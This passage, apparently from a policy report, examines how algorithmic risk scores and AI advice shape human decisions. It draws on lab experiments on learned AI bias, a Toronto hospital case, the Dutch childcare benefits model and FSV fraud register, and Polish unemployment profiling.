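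The network enlarged the bias because the human judgments were inconsistent. When the examples give a program little else to go on, it can improve its predictions by favouring the more common answer. To test this explanation, Glickman and Sharot trained the network on labels that were 97% accurate and had the same small tilt towards "sad", and it reproduced the tilt without enlarging it. If a public agency trained a tool on its own inconsistent past decisions, the tool could likewise become more biased than the staff had been, and it would then start a feedback loop with that larger bias.

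Fifty new participants first judged 150 sets alone and called 49.9% of them sad. They then judged 300 more. For each set, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own. They changed about a third of the answers the network disagreed with, which again is deference. But their first answers, given before they saw the network's answer for that set, shifted too. In those first answers they called 56.3% of the 300 sets sad on average, rising from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last.

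Advice from other people had much less effect. A separate group who saw human participants' answers changed only 11% of the answers that their partner disagreed with, and their first answers did not shift significantly. The comparison is slightly unfair because the human partners called only about 55% of the sets sad, which left less bias to pick up. Glickman and Sharot therefore ran the experiment twice more with the descriptions swapped. By the last block, people who saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person called 55% of the sets sad, as did people who saw human answers but believed they came from an AI. The stronger bias in the network's answers and the belief that a machine had produced them both seem to have contributed to the network's larger effect.

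People can learn good judgment in the same way. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 participants estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right, again before seeing an algorithm's estimate. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. One that overestimated by about 25 points raised their estimates by about two points, and by about five in a follow-up where people worked with it for longer. Measured against what each algorithm was meant to do, the two influenced participants about equally, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them much more. Visa officers who told inspectors that they ignored the routing could likewise have underestimated its influence in good faith.

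These shifts are better described as a change in general tendency than as a rule, since nobody learned that a particular kind of face counted as sad. Glickman and Sharot also measured the participants while they were still working with the AI, and leave open how long the effect lasts. The experiment does confirm that making people decide first, the usual remedy for automation bias, doesn't stop them from learning from earlier outputs.

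### A nurse who came to anticipate the model

The nearest equivalent in real work comes from the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto. SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care* describes Mandy Rickard, a nurse practitioner who leads a clinic for children with hydronephrosis, a kidney condition linked to blockages in the urinary tract. She reads kidney ultrasounds almost every day, and some of the children then have an invasive nuclear scan. She also oversaw an AI model that predicted how severe each case was.

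The model was in a silent trial, in which researchers run a model on current patients without using it to decide their care. *The silent trial*, a paper about testing a model for the same condition, describes the usual safeguard of hiding the predictions from the clinicians who treat the patients. Rickard, who was overseeing the model, learned its behaviour well enough to predict how it would classify an ultrasound. Over three years, the share of children with hydronephrosis whom she sent for nuclear scans fell from 80% to 58%.

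Her team named the effect "induced belief revision", a change in a clinician's judgment that comes from contact with an AI project and can continue without the AI. They distinguished two forms. In the model-induced form, the clinician repeatedly sees the model's inputs and outputs and begins to predict its output for new cases. In the data-induced form, the clinician develops an intuition from collecting and labelling the data. Only the model-induced form resembles an informal rulebook, because a person who labels thousands of images may improve through practice even if the model never produces an output.

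Rickard also gained three more years of experience in that time, and there was no comparable nurse who had never seen the model. SickKids reports that nothing else in her practice had changed and attributes her improvement to the model. That is plausible, especially since she could predict the model's outputs, but a single case without a control is weak evidence that the model caused it.

The hospital regards the change as beneficial because it spared children an invasive procedure. Confirming this would also require knowing whether any serious blockage went undetected among the children who no longer had the scan, and SickKids' account gives no figure for this. The team warned that the same process could make care worse if nobody watched for it, and suggested limiting clinicians' exposure to a model under test, especially where one person provides most of the critical care.

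*The silent trial* shows the reason for that caution. When its researchers first ran their model on current patients, its score on a standard measure of accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.50, no better than guessing. Among other things, the patients' ages and the format of the images had changed since they built the model. The score recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91 after they corrected these problems, but anyone who had learned from the earlier predictions would have learned from noise. Exposure to a model's predictions can also spoil later evaluations, because a trial that gives a nurse the model will find that it adds little if she already decides as the model would.

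### Physicians who discount an AI and physicians who follow one

People can't learn much from outputs they disregard, and professionals often disregard them, as field studies of child protection and bail scores have also found. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, surveyed 372 Danish primary care physicians about invented patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. The physicians estimated the probability of infection, saw a positive or negative result, and then estimated it again. Some saw the result of a dipstick, the quick urine test they use in daily practice, and others saw the result of a hypothetical AI tool. The researchers described the two as equally accurate, with a positive result for 80% of infected patients and a negative one for 60% of uninfected patients.

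Physicians changed their estimate by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result and by about 11 points, or 41% less, after an AI result. Roughly a third of those who saw the AI's results barely changed their estimates in most cases, compared with 7% of those who saw the dipstick results.

They also misjudged what the AI's results meant. With these accuracy figures, a negative result is stronger evidence than a positive one. For a physician who starts at 50%, the table compares the correct final estimate with the one implied by the average responses that Huang and colleagues measured.

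| | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct calculation | 67% | 25% |
| Physicians' response to the dipstick | 68% | 23% |
| Physicians' response to the AI tool | 65% | 35% |

The physicians were nearly perfect with the dipstick, but with the AI they moved 15 points in either direction, as if its positive and negative results were equally informative. This was partly because some of them ignored the tool, but those who used it also gave its negative results too little weight, while responding to its positive results as strongly as to a positive dipstick. As a result, physicians were 38% less likely to drop a planned antibiotic prescription after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

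Huang and colleagues think training explains the difference. Physicians learn that this dipstick test is better at ruling out an infection than at confirming one, but nobody had taught them a corresponding rule for the AI, and they did not work one out from the accuracy figures they were given. Officials who see flags may have the same problem. Depending on how an agency sets its tool, the absence of a flag may be much stronger or much weaker evidence than its presence, and staff without training could easily assume the two are equally strong.

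In a second stage of the survey, the physicians tended to count the same evidence twice. They saw an AI result and a dipstick result together. The researchers told some physicians that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, so the dipstick added nothing, and told others that the two results were independent. Both groups changed their estimates by about the same amount. A benefits officer could make the same mistake by treating a missing receipt and a "high risk" flag as separate grounds for suspicion when the missing receipt had helped trigger the flag.

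This survey suggests that people don't simply absorb whatever an AI produces, but it measured first reactions, not learning. Each physician judged a handful of written cases with a hypothetical tool and never found out which patients were infected. The physicians also had little reason to fear blame for ignoring the tool. None of them mentioned liability when asked what they had considered, and Danish compensation for medical injuries does not assign responsibility to individual professionals. Officials who expect to be questioned about every override may feel less free to ignore a flag.

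Physicians behaved very differently when they had no knowledge of their own to check the AI against. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked practising physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless, and the physicians could have discovered this from seeing whether each patient recovered.

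In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, the drug worked equally well for both groups. Physicians gave it to 89% of the patients with the favourable label but only 56% of the others, who therefore missed a useful treatment more often. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the rest. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated its effectiveness at 68 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47 for the rest, although the correct rating was zero for both.

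Their own choices help to explain why experience did not correct them. In the second experiment, an average physician treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw about 16 recover. Of the other 30, the physician treated about 11 and saw about eight recover. The recovery rate was the same, but the first group produced twice as many apparent successes. Only about seven "highly sensitive" patients went untreated, which left few recoveries that could have shown the drug was useless. Visa officers have even less to learn from, since they never find out what a refused applicant would have done.

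Vinas and colleagues accept that the physicians may have acted sensibly. Doctors learn to rely on established classifications, and these physicians faced an unknown disease with no history, symptoms or guidelines. The labels stayed on the screen throughout, so the experiment shows that physicians deferred to the labels and held a false belief about what they meant, but not that physicians applied a criterion unaided.

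The Danish physicians knew the disease and could weigh the symptoms, while participants in the drug experiment, with its fictitious patients, had almost nothing to go on except the label. The two studies differed in many other ways, but this difference seems likely to matter. An official with little information in the file, an unexplained flag and a few minutes to decide is probably closer to the participants in the drug experiment, while one who knows the family well or has specialist training is closer to the Danish physicians.

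### Warnings as a remedy

The simplest remedy is to tell people that the algorithm makes mistakes, though many already know this. In the third of the 2023 tissue experiments, 81% of participants said afterwards that they had noticed errors in the AI's recommendations, and many still followed the recommendations. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) used the same kind of task to test whether an explicit warning beforehand would help.

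In the first experiment, 175 students were divided into three groups. One was told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and the third was given no figure. With the AI on, the groups misclassified 13%, 20% and 29%, respectively, of the samples that the AI had labelled wrongly. Although the two statements are equivalent, only the warning about errors produced a statistically significant improvement over no information, late in the assisted phase. After the AI was removed, the error rates were 7%, 13% and 19%, in the same order, but these differences were not statistically significant.

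The group given no figure estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true rate of 17%, but copied its mistakes most often. To avoid a systematic error, people need to know which cases it affects, and they can't learn that from an average error rate. Staff in one visa office worked out that the "non-complex" label was unreliable for certain application centres, which was more useful to know than any general warning.

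A second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, used a general message that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. The message cut the error rate from about 30% to 17% with the AI on, and from about 28% to 14% afterwards. The third experiment repeated this with 243 people and added a group who received the message but never used the AI.

| | While the AI was on | After it was switched off |
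|---|---|---|
| AI users, warned | 32% | 15% |
| AI users, not warned | 35% | 24% |
| Never used the AI | 4% | 6% |

This time the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on, and warned users made eight times as many of these errors as people working without the AI. After it was turned off, the unwarned users still did significantly worse than people who had never used it, but the warned users did not. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the learned bias. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the warned and unwarned users did not differ significantly from each other, and the warned users' error rate was still more than double that of people who had worked alone. In the first two experiments, warnings also made no significant difference to how people classified the ambiguous 50/50 samples. Warning staff seems reasonable because it takes very little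 effort, but an agency should not expect a warning to replace finding and correcting the tool's systematic errors.

### From the experiments to public offices

Public offices share some of the conditions under which people learned the AI's rule. Participants saw many outputs in the same form, got no explanation of them and had little reason to think hard about each case. At the 2017 benchmark, a Croydon officer handling green applications would have decided more than 60 cases a day, the number of samples in the tissue task. Staff who use flags could therefore plausibly learn an algorithm's rule in the same way.

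Other conditions were far more favourable to learning than an office would be. The tissue samples differed in one visible feature, and the AI was wrong about one mixture every time. A benefit claim has dozens of features, and the score may depend on records that the officer never sees. Officials might learn nothing from such outputs, like the Danish caseworkers who could not make sense of a prediction of long-term unemployment. They might also learn the wrong thing, like the benefits officer who became wary of people who move house. None of these experiments tested whether people make that sort of mistake. The researchers could also count errors in the tissue task because each sample had a correct answer. A learned criterion would be harder to notice where an official may lawfully either pay or refuse, because there is no single correct answer to compare the decision with.

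The experiments do not show that a criterion would spread through an office either. The closest evidence is one stage of Glickman and Sharot's research, in which people watched earlier participants' answers and then judged new faces on their own. They ended up about as biased as the people they had watched, but people tend to be that biased in this task anyway. They also saw only strangers' answers on a screen. No colleague explained a rule or expected them to follow it, so this stage did not test a shared office rule. None of the experiments involved a software constraint, since participants could always choose either answer.

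An agency could fill part of this gap when it introduces a tool in some offices before others. It could ask staff in every office to decide the same set of past files, without flags, before the tool arrives and again some months later. If it later switched the tool off, it could give those files to newcomers to test for a shared office rule.

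## Fraud signals in the Dutch tax and benefits administration

From 2013 to 2019, the staff who reviewed Dutch childcare and rent benefits knew that a computer model had rated a claim as risky, but nobody told them why. Like the physicians in the drug experiment, they had an unexplained label, but they also had a file and could ask the claimant for documents.

Their work became part of the childcare benefits scandal, which brought down the government. The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare, and in 2020 about 583,000 households received this help, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the national data protection authority. The benefits agency, then a branch of the tax administration, pays monthly advances based on the income and childcare hours that parents expect. After the year ends, it calculates the final amount and reclaims any excess. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare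 benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes how the tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud. Most came from low-income families, and people from ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately.

The scandal involved two systems that are easy to confuse. The risk classification model scored claims for childcare and rent benefit and picked some for a person to review. The Fraud Signalling Facility, known by its Dutch initials FSV, was a register in which the whole tax administration stored tips and suspicions about people. The systems were connected. The administration used FSV data in 2013 to help set up the model, and some people whose claims the model selected later appeared in FSV. The model calculated new scores every month, but an entry in FSV could stay there for years.

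### How the model selected claims

Once a month, before the agency paid out, the model gave each new or changed claim a score between 0 and 1. According to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament, staff had built it from thousands of claims that reviewers had judged correct or incorrect. For childcare benefit, its indicators included income, earlier benefit debts, the number of children, whether the claimant had a partner, and the distance between home and nursery. The average score was 0.05, and over 90% of claims scored below 0.2. The agency sent reviewers as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time for, with no fixed cutoff, so the same score could lead to a review in one month and to automatic payment in another.

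One indicator recorded whether the claimant had Dutch nationality. Staff included it partly because of the "Bulgarian fraud", a benefits scandal at the time, and partly because in their experience people without Dutch nationality made more mistakes. This is the reverse of an informal rulebook, because a belief among staff became part of the algorithm. The model then gave the indicator less and less weight as it received more correct claims from people without Dutch nationality. The agency removed it from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019.

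Another indicator was the time since a claimant's citizen service number had been activated, used as a sign of how long the person had lived in the country. The table compares selected childcare claimants with all recipients, using figures from *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, which the government sent to parliament in April 2022.

| | Selected claimants | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
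| Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Average annual income of claimant | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Average number of children | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Average monthly working hours needed to justify the childcare claimed | 147 | 57 |
| Median years since citizen number activated | 2 | 28 |

Reviewers mostly saw lone parents on low incomes, and they saw none of the claims the model had passed. Any system that looked for expensive errors would have selected many people on low incomes, because they receive the largest benefits. Some rent indicators were also easy to spot. The rent was a multiple of ten euros in 42% of selected claims and 6% of all claims, and a round figure might mean that the claimant had guessed the rent instead of copying it from the contract. Staff could therefore have learned these patterns, but no investigation tested whether they did.

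### What a reviewer could do with the flag

The ministry told parliament that reviewers knew neither the score nor the reason for selection. PwC's *Onderzoek gebruik risicoscores van het risicoclassificatiemodel* (2023), an investigation for the ministry, adds that they did know the score was high. Reviewers first judged whether a claim looked risky and could approve it without further inquiry. If they inquired further, they asked for evidence as their instructions required. Several employees told PwC that reviewers may also have searched the documents especially carefully for a problem that would confirm the high score.

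Nobody has named the feature that raised the score, so a reviewer can't check whether the model was right about it. But the law sets many conditions for a benefit, and failing any of them will seem to justify the flag. A reviewer who cuts a benefit over a missing childcare contract, for example, has supplied a reason that played no part in the flag.

From 2014 to 2019 the model selected 92,882 claims. PwC counted 76,222 investigations, which led to 61,591 reductions and 5,929 increases. Reviewers therefore cut about four in five of the claims they investigated, but this is weaker support for the model than it appears, because some of the cuts were made when documents were missing. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (Dienst Toeslagen, 2024), the agency's study of its own reviews, examined 100 childcare claims that the model had selected and reviewers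 had stopped. Reviewers had written to 92 of these claimants for documents and got no complete reply from 88. They sent a reminder to only six of the 88, although the law required one before payments could stop. In such cases the agency had established that documents were missing, but not that the family had no right to the money.

The agency also retrained the model on reviewed claims. If the agency recorded these stopped claims as incorrect, the model would have learned, in part, to recognise people who struggle with official letters. That would be a feedback loop like the one campaigners alleged in the visa system. The agency added some randomly chosen claims to the training examples, which helps when staff check one group more than another, but not when reviewers reach the wrong conclusions.

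Dienst Toeslagen compared 1,200 model-selected claims with 1,200 that reached reviewers in other ways, and found no sign that the flag made reviewers harsher. For childcare, the comparison group consisted of people selected because they received large benefits. After an incomplete reply, reviewers sent reminders to 32% of model-selected childcare claimants and 7% of the comparison group. They also telephoned model-selected claimants, or their landlords and nurseries, more often.

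The main difference was in a mark called "treat differently", which sent all of a person's later claims and changes to a reviewer. The table shows how many of the 100 childcare claimants in each group received it.

| Result of the review | Selected by the model | Selected for a large benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit stopped | 91 | 51 |
| Cut by at least 45% | 49 | 24 |
| Cut by less than 45% | 26 | 20 |
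| Unchanged | 3 | 27 |
| Raised | 7 | 20 |

Reviewers marked fewer of the claimants whose benefit stayed the same or went up, whereas a general suspicion left by the model's flag should have led them to mark more. But they marked nearly everyone whose benefit they stopped, although their instructions left the choice to them. This uniformity suggests a shared office rule to make sure that people whose claims were stopped couldn't simply apply again. The rule depended on the result of the review, so staff hadn't drawn it from the model's outputs.

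The study has a serious weakness, because the agency regarded the comparison claims as high risk too. An earlier reviewer had marked the claims in the rent group "treat differently", and the agency later accepted that this group was unsuitable for comparison. The study can show that a flag from the model was no worse than other grounds for suspicion, but not how reviewers would have treated the same claims without grounds for suspicion. To test that, the agency would have needed to mix unflagged claims into the reviewers' work without telling them which were which.

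### Whether staff believed some flags more than others

The agency found no mention of nationality in any of the 2,400 files. That doesn't rule out an influence, since a name can suggest a person's background and a reviewer is unlikely to record that it mattered. *Human AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, describes relevant experiments and uses the term "selective adherence" for following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype.

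Their participants, all in the Netherlands, made decisions about the contracts of fictional teachers after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance. Each participant was told that the predictions came from either an algorithm or a human expert. In two studies, with 605 and 904 people, participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias, though people could still have relied too much on both. Selective adherence appeared in the study with 904 people, which also varied the teachers' ethnic background.

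Selective adherence did not reappear when the researchers repeated the design with civil servants, possibly because officials were wary of this mistake so soon after the childcare scandal. They may also be less prone to it than the general public, or the earlier result may have been a chance finding. Because of the timing, the study provides little evidence of how reviewers behaved while the model was running. If those reviewers did show selective adherence, the model would have supplied the flags and the reviewers would have chosen which ones to trust based on their existing beliefs.

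### An entry in the FSV register

The tax administration used FSV from November 2013 to February 2020. By the end it held 542,284 entries about at least 244,273 people. Some entries dated from 2000 because staff had copied them from an older application. These figures come from Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Belastingdienst Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (2021). About 87% of entries concerned taxes and 10% concerned benefits. The register also included entries about children and an estimated 1,500 entries about victims of fraud.

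An invented case shows how an entry could travel, using only practices that the authority documented. Someone emails the tax administration to say that a neighbour, whom we can call Karim, drives an expensive car. An employee in the department for small and medium-sized businesses enters Karim's citizen number in FSV and copies the tip into a text box. One employee told the authority that nine times out of ten staff didn't believe such a tip, but that they recorded every one. (The benefits branch was more selective and entered only about 10% of the reports it received.)

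When the employee saves the tip, FSV displays how often Karim's number already appears. According to an internal assessment, a single tip did not count, but two might justify a closer look. The other entry, however, might only be a request for information from another public body, such as a municipality checking whether someone qualified for social assistance. Staff recorded these requests in FSV too because, in their experience, many of the people other authorities asked about also deserved the tax office's attention.

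The tax departments generally did not record the results of investigations in FSV, the register of fraud signals, so a suspicion stayed there even if a colleague had looked into the tip and found nothing. In May 2019 more than 5,000 employees could open the register, and about 3,700 of them turned out not to need it. Those with the most limited access could see only whether a person was listed, so they could not tell an unverified tip from a neighbour apart from a proven fraud.

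Karim later has to repay a benefit and asks to pay in affordable instalments. In some cases, the administration automatically refused such requests, or refused to help restructure a person's debts, because the person was in FSV. If a clerk refused Karim because he was listed, the clerk would be deferring to a flag whose content they might not have read. If the procedure left the clerk no choice, it would work like a software constraint. Karim probably wouldn't find out, because the administration didn't tell people they were listed and wouldn't have revealed the entry even if he had asked to see his data.

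The authority thought it quite possible that staff regarded everyone in the FSV register as a potential fraudster. It inferred this from the register's name and design, without observing staff make decisions. The automatic refusals are firmer evidence, because ministers admitted them to parliament.

### Risk scores in other decisions

The model's scores were also shared, though less widely. Staff in the benefits agency could generally get them on request, but the team that held them refused requests from outside. PwC could not reconstruct individual requests because nobody had recorded them.

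A screening team used the scores for possible mistakes on claims as evidence when it considered reports of organised fraud. It wrote short assessments to decide whether to investigate, for example, a childcare provider and the parents who used it. PwC found the scores of more than 9,000 people in 41 of 79 such assessments. In three of them, the agency decided to open a case partly because of high scores, which belonged to a total of 139 people.

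The agency also used the scores to propose addresses for joint inspections with other public bodies. The scores contributed to the choice of 107 addresses and were the only reason for choosing 56 of them. Inspections led to a change in benefits at 11 of the 107 addresses, about 10%. When the model was used for its original purpose, reviewers had cut 66% of the claims it selected. The two kinds of check differ too much for an exact comparison, but a high hit rate in one use clearly does not predict the hit rate in another.

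Other uses were more benign. The agency mapped the scores to decide where a temporary help desk would help most. In 2015 it considered approving all low-scoring claims without review, and first checked random samples of them to see whether the scores were reliable. British inspectors found that this kind of check was missing for green visa applications. The Dutch checks proved too much work, and the agency dropped the plan in 2016.

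### Unwritten rules and their origins

The investigations document several rules of thumb that staff applied or built into their systems. Few came from an algorithm.

| Rule | Origin |
|---|---|
| Anyone whose tax return a selection rule has picked out counts as a fraud | Tax staff, who ended up correcting about 80% of those returns |
| A benefit debt above a certain amount shows intent or gross negligence | The agency, probably its managers; no risk score needed |
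| Two tips about a person matter more than one | The people who designed FSV, which counted entries |
| A person about whom another authority asks questions deserves attention | Staff experience, with some statistical support |
| A large benefit carries a large risk of error | Older practice in supervising benefits, later a selection rule |
| People without Dutch nationality make more mistakes | Staff experience and the "Bulgarian fraud", later a model indicator |

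The 80% rule is the closest match to an informal rulebook. Each year, computerised selection rules picked out income tax returns with suspicious deductions, and staff uploaded the names to FSV in bulk from a spreadsheet. An employee told Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that they ticked the "fraud" box for everyone by default because about 80% of the people whose returns they checked could not prove their deductions. The same employee acknowledged that an incorrect return is not necessarily fraudulent. At that rate, about 200 of every 1,000 people on the list had submitted a return that needed no correction, and it is not known how many of the other 800 intended to commit fraud.

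Staff had drawn this rule from what happened to an algorithm's past selections, and they shared it. But it didn't make them suspicious of returns that the selection rules had passed, so it falls short of a learned criterion that people apply unaided. It also concerned income tax, not childcare benefit. The employee gave a more mundane reason for the default, saying that staff thought nobody would do anything with the box. The department stopped the uploads in early 2018 because it never used the entries itself, but thousands of colleagues could still see them.

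The benefits branch made a similar mistake on a smaller scale, ticking "fraud" for some reports before anyone had finished investigating them because they seemed obvious. In its 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht*, a parliamentary inquiry also criticized the agency for confusing the risk of error with the risk of fraud when it used the model, which it had built to find claims with errors.

When people could not repay a benefit at once, the administration considered whether the debt had arisen through intent or gross negligence. If so, it could refuse a personal repayment plan. This decision should depend on what the person knew or meant, but Dienst Toeslagen mentions periods in which any debt above a certain amount was directly labelled as intent or gross negligence. Applying this rule required no algorithm. Dienst Toeslagen doesn't state the amount or who introduced the rule. Because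 the rule applied for whole periods, it looks more like an instruction from above than a habit among clerks.

The rule may explain why the label was much more common in childcare, where debts tend to be larger. Among claims the model selected, PwC found the label in 2,751 of 26,054 childcare cases (11%) and 599 of 66,828 rent cases (1%). The agency's own counts are slightly higher. Neither investigation could establish how many of these labels resulted from the model's selection. The label's consequences could be severe. The standard plan spread a debt over 24 months, so a family that owed €12,000 would pay €500 a month, about 40% of the average income of the childcare claimants the model selected.

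### Whether strict law did more harm than the model

The model's defenders can argue that it only chose which claims to check, and that the harm came from what happened after that. The law was strict, and the agency applied it strictly until the end of 2019, so a family could lose its whole benefit over a small mistake and be left with a large debt. Politicians had demanded action after the "Bulgarian fraud", which is also why the agency rushed to introduce the model.

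In the agency's file study, the authorities later recognised as victims of the scandal 146 of 500 childcare claimants selected by the model and 145 of 500 selected because their benefit was large. These figures exclude a sixth group of 100 on each side, whom the agency had sampled because they were already recognised victims. By January 2024, about 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people whose claims the model had selected had been recognised as victims. Most of the falsely accused parents must have come under suspicion in some other way, although Amnesty International attributes tens of thousands of false accusations to the algorithm.

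But a strict law harms only the families whose mistakes are found, and the model helped determine which families those were. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 families make a small mistake, whatever their income, and that a family loses its benefit if its mistake is found. If staff check half the poor families and a twentieth of the others, 150 of every 1,000 poor families lose their benefit, compared with 15 of every 1,000 other families. A lenient law would have made the model's bias far less damaging. Random selection would have spread the losses more evenly, but each family whose mistake was found would still have lost just as much.

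The official findings support both parts of this account. The Ministerie van Financiën acknowledged that checks meant to prevent large debts had often created them because the law was strict. It also acknowledged that it could not rule out bias in the model. The 2024 inquiry concluded that use of the model had led to unequal treatment and had stigmatised people. It criticised the lack of any statistical correction for bias, among other faults.

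### Fines and redress

In December 2021 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister €2.75 million for unlawful use of nationality data, including in the childcare model. It imposed a second fine, of €3.7 million, over the FSV register on 7 April 2022 in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2022). The largest part, €1 million, was for running the register without a statutory basis, and another €750,000 was for incorrect and outdated entries, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’*. The government accepted in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2023) that the administration should never have used FSV.

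Parents recognised as victims of the childcare scandal can receive compensation, including for harm that followed a review triggered by the model. When Dienst Toeslagen published its study in December 2024, there was still no decision on whether selection by the model should itself entitle people to a payment. By then the agency had deleted all "treat differently" marks more than a year old and tightened the rules for adding new ones. It was also running a second trial of a new selection model for rent benefit. The agency stressed that a person must always review the claims a model selects, as was already the case under the old model.

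## Unemployment profiling in Poland

From May 2014 to June 2019, Polish labour offices had to place every unemployed person in one of three "profiles of assistance", which determined what help the person could receive. A client counsellor interviewed the person and entered most of the answers that a program used to propose a profile. Dutch reviewers, by contrast, had no influence over the score that brought a claim to their desks. Polish counsellors could also change the proposed profile, but official figures suggest that they almost never did.

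### How an interview became a profile

The questionnaire had 24 questions with fixed answers. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018), which is based on fieldwork in labour offices, the program answered eight of them from existing records, such as the person's age, sex, education and time out of work. The counsellor filled in the other 16. Each answer or combination of answers earned between 0 and 8 points, and more points meant the person seemed harder to employ. The program added up the points for two variables, "distance from the labour market" and "readiness" for work, multiplied them by coefficients and compared the result with fixed boundaries.

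The table shows what each profile meant. The time limits apply to the individual action plan, a schedule of steps towards a job, and come from Flaszyńska's *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* (2020).

| Profile | Intended for | Help available | Longest action plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Active people who need little support | Job placement, and some other services in justified cases | 180 days |
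| II | People who need support | The full range, including training, internships and subsidised work | 540 days |
| III | People far from the labour market | Special programmes or outsourced services, if the local office had any | 720 days |

About a third of the unemployed were in profile III, and few offices ran the special programmes, so offices offered most people in that profile almost nothing. Over the five years, internship referrals made up 9.9% of the help offices gave to people in profile II and 0.8% of the help they gave to people in profile III.

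The ministry adjusted the formula to put roughly a set share of the unemployed in each profile, rather than to estimate anyone's chances of finding work, as many profiling tools do. An internal ministry report from 2013 set the target at 60% in profile II and 20% in each of the others, and in 2015 the ministry quietly changed it to 70% and 15%. A group of ministry officials and labour office staff had agreed on the questions and the first version of the points through discussion. Some of them believed that many people registered only to get free health insurance, and the questionnaire counted that reason against a jobseeker, so the algorithm included a belief held by staff, as with the Dutch nationality indicator.

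The ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and its list of answers from jobseekers, in case people gave false answers to get help. It also kept the scoring secret until an administrative court ruled against it in 2016. One jobseeker told the researchers that the interview had come as a surprise, and did not know that profiles existed.

### Why counsellors rarely changed a profile

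In a 2015 letter to the heads of labour offices, the ministry reported that counsellors had changed the proposed profile in 0.58% of cases. The common claim that they changed fewer than one in 100 is correct for this early period, which covers at most the first 19 months. A later count put the rate at under 4%, so the claim may not hold for all five years. The ministry also found that 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so about half knew how to do it and were sometimes willing to, but they did it rarely. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, and 0.58% of 234 is between one and two people.

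One reason counsellors accepted the proposed profiles was that they had to type a justification if they changed one, but not if they left it alone. The system logged every change, so the ministry could inspect the justifications. The program displayed a warning, highlighted in green, to remind counsellors of this.

Counsellors also had very little time. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite ministry statistics showing that the average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to fill in. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. If writing a justification took three minutes, a modest figure made up for illustration, it would have lengthened the average interview by more than half.

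It is less clear how much counsellors believed in the system. The ministry promoted profiling as an objective alternative to the subjective judgments of staff. Niklas, who researched profiling for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reports that many clerks treated the computer as the definitive decision-maker. But a clerk who is in a hurry or afraid of an inspection will behave the same way as one who trusts the program. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that staff were reluctant to override the algorithm even though they were critical of it. When the ministry surveyed 327 labour offices in 2016, 44.6% said profiling did not help them direct assistance better, and 21.4% found it hard to say whether it was useful. Time pressure and fear of being questioned therefore seem to explain the low override rate better than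 faith in the tool.

Some staff appear to have regarded the profile as beyond their control. Flaszyńska notes that they explained their limited help by saying that the assigned profile ruled out anything more. The law did restrict the help available within each profile, but counsellors formally decided which profile to assign and could change it. Staff who accepted the profile without question were deferring to the program, even if they experienced the profile as a software constraint.

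### Working backwards from the profile

A counsellor who disagreed with the likely result could also influence the answers before the program calculated it. One question was what the person was ready to do to improve their chances of finding work. The fixed answers included moving house, commuting for more than an hour and a half each way, working part-time, working without a contract and "I'm not ready to do anything". In its handbook, the ministry treated every answer except the last as a sign of the right attitude, even working without a contract, although Polish labour law requires a written one.

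Suppose a jobseeker, Anna, says she would commute that far if the pay were good enough. A counsellor who wants to get her into profile II can tick the long commute, then ask about part-time work, shifts and moving house, and tick each one she agrees to. A counsellor who considers her a hopeless case can read out the question once, wait while she hesitates, and tick that she isn't ready to do anything. Anna can't see what the counsellor has ticked. In both cases the counsellor will accept the profile the program proposes, so the system will record no override.

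The fieldwork documents much of this freedom. Counsellors reworded questions and skipped some when they thought they knew the answer. One counsellor, talking about the question Anna was asked, said "we need to steer" the conversation. But she was explaining how hard people found the question, and may have wanted only a usable answer, whatever profile it led to.

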